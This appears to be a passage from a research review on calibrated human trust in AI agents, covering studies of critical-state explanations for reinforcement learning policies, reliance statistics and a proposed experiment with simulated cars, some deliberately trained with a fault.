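In their first study, 72 people saw sets of critical states for a Pong policy. The researchers built the sets by hand and put an error in some of them. A set in which the policy took the wrong action greatly reduced people's trust and willingness to use the policy (p < 0.0001). A set with an important state missing did not significantly reduce either. This matters because critical states, like HIGHLIGHTS clips, leave out dangers that the policy has never learned to avoid, so a viewer would have to notice that those dangers are missing.

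In the second study, 60 people judged two policies for driving on a highway. The better one crashed about once every 700 steps, and the worse one about once every 640. Participants saw ten critical states for each policy, a selection of random states, or a minute of continuous driving. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in new scenes.

Only people who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). They were also less inclined than the other groups to take control from either policy, so they relied on both more while telling them apart better. Their trust ratings showed the same pattern only weakly (p = 0.1), so a study that collected only ratings would probably have missed the effect.

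Even this result does not show that people's trust was appropriate. The main test combined seven critical scenes, and the worse policy failed in only some of them. People may have learned to distrust that policy in general without learning where it fails. They also rated only what they would do, and their answers had no consequences.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. Participants answered puzzle questions with advice from an AI system that was right on six questions out of ten. The study did not examine reinforcement learning policies. The table shows how often people agreed with the AI's correct answers and how often they replaced its wrong answers with the right ones.

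| Questions | What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Corrected it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual patterns | Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual patterns | Probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Verbal logic | Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Verbal logic | Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Verbal logic | Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% |
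| Verbal logic | Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the visual puzzles, people shown explanations were less than half as likely to correct an error as people shown probabilities. However, each group had only 20 people, and the revised version of the paper reports that correction rates did not differ significantly between the kinds of support (p = 0.055). The explanations and the probabilities also came from different models, so the two groups saw different errors.

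On the logic questions, agreement and correction rates were both highest with explanations from a language model, but people still failed to correct more than half of the errors. The paper reports identical test statistics for correction and overall accuracy on these questions, so one is probably a copying mistake.

The correction rate also underestimates how often people doubted the AI, because it counts only those who then found the right answer, and people working alone solved 24.6% of the visual puzzles. A study of drivers would similarly need to separate deciding to take over from stopping the car in time.

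In a smaller experiment, 27 people answered visual puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, was 3.66 alone and 3.61 after seeing the answer, and the explanation raised it to 3.81 without improving accuracy.

### When reliance rises but discrimination falls

In an invented study, people can let an agent do a job or do it themselves. The table shows how often they rely on a good agent and on a poor one.

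| | Without explanations | With explanations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the good agent | 75% | 90% | +15 points |
| Reliance on the poor agent | 60% | 85% | +25 points |
| Average reliance | 67.5% | 87.5% | +20 points |
| Discrimination (good minus poor) | 15 points | 5 points | −10 points |

Explanations increased trust by 20 percentage points on average, but reporting only the average would hide that trust increased more for the poor agent than for the good one. Differences in percentage points tend to shrink as rates approach 100%, so the odds should be checked as well. Without explanations, the odds of relying on the good agent are twice those of relying on the poor one (3 to 1 compared with 1.5 to 1). With explanations, they are only about 1.6 times as high.

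Whether the explanations leave users worse off depends on how serious each mistake is and how common poor agents are. Suppose the good agent succeeds 95% of the time, the poor agent 50% and a person working alone 80%. The explanations then raise the success rate with the good agent from 91.3% to 93.5% and lower it with the poor agent from 62% to 54.5%. If the two agents are equally common, overall success falls from 76.6% to 74.0%. If fewer than about 23% of the agents are poor, overall success rises, even though people have become worse at telling the agents apart. A study should therefore report reliance on each agent separately, so that readers can account for how common poor agents are and how serious mistakes are in their own situation.

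The same calculation works for one agent in different situations. For a car with the lamp policy, we would compare how much a passenger relies on the car when the lamp works and when it is broken. A passenger who relies on it equally in both cases has not learned that the policy depends on the lamp.

### A study plan

A study of appropriate trust could use simulated cars, some with a known fault. The researchers would train several cars to brake for obstacles and several to brake for the lamp, then test each car in states where the two signals conflict to confirm that it relies on the intended one. Using several cars of each kind makes the results less likely to depend on a quirk of one policy. The study needs cars without the fault because participants could otherwise do well by distrusting every car.

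Each participant would belong to one of three groups:

1. The behaviour-only group watches clips of the car.
2. The explanation group watches the same clips and reads a true explanation.
3. The misleading-explanation group watches the same clips and reads an explanation written for the other kind of car.

Separate groups avoid the problem in the student survey about planted hints, where everyone saw the plain videos first. All three groups should have the same total time. The misleading explanation must match the true one in length and style, and the researchers should tell participants afterwards that it was misleading.

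The misleading group is meant to show whether the content of an explanation matters. In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues point out that research has neglected the effects of incorrect explanations. *Don't Be Fooled* reports an experiment in which incorrect explanations misled the 160 participants, though it concerned AI advice in general rather than reinforcement learning. If people in the car study rate true and misleading explanations equally highly, then ratings don't indicate whether an explanation is true. If the two groups also rely on the cars in the same way, people are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

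The test would use scenes that do not appear in the clips, including some in which the obstacle's lamp is broken. In each scene, participants would first predict whether the car will brake and then either let it drive or take over. Their pay would depend on the result. They would rate their trust and satisfaction at the end, so that these questions do not make them suspicious during the test. The clips show the lamp and the obstacle only together, so if participants can tell the two kinds of car apart, they must have learned how from the explanation.

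Researchers should randomise the order of the scenes and withhold each result until the end, because people's vigilance may fade quickly after they see a failure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants checked work by AI agents that sometimes contained hidden defects. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small.

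The study would also need to be much larger than most of those above. Suppose each person makes one decision about a sound car and one about a faulty car, and the true rates are those in the invented reliance table. About 32 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point rise in average reliance at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the 10-point fall in discrimination would take about 506 per group. Asking each person for more decisions reduces that number, but less than proportionally, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. With around 33 people per group, as in the Pac-Man study, researchers could easily find that explanations increase trust but miss that the extra trust is misplaced.
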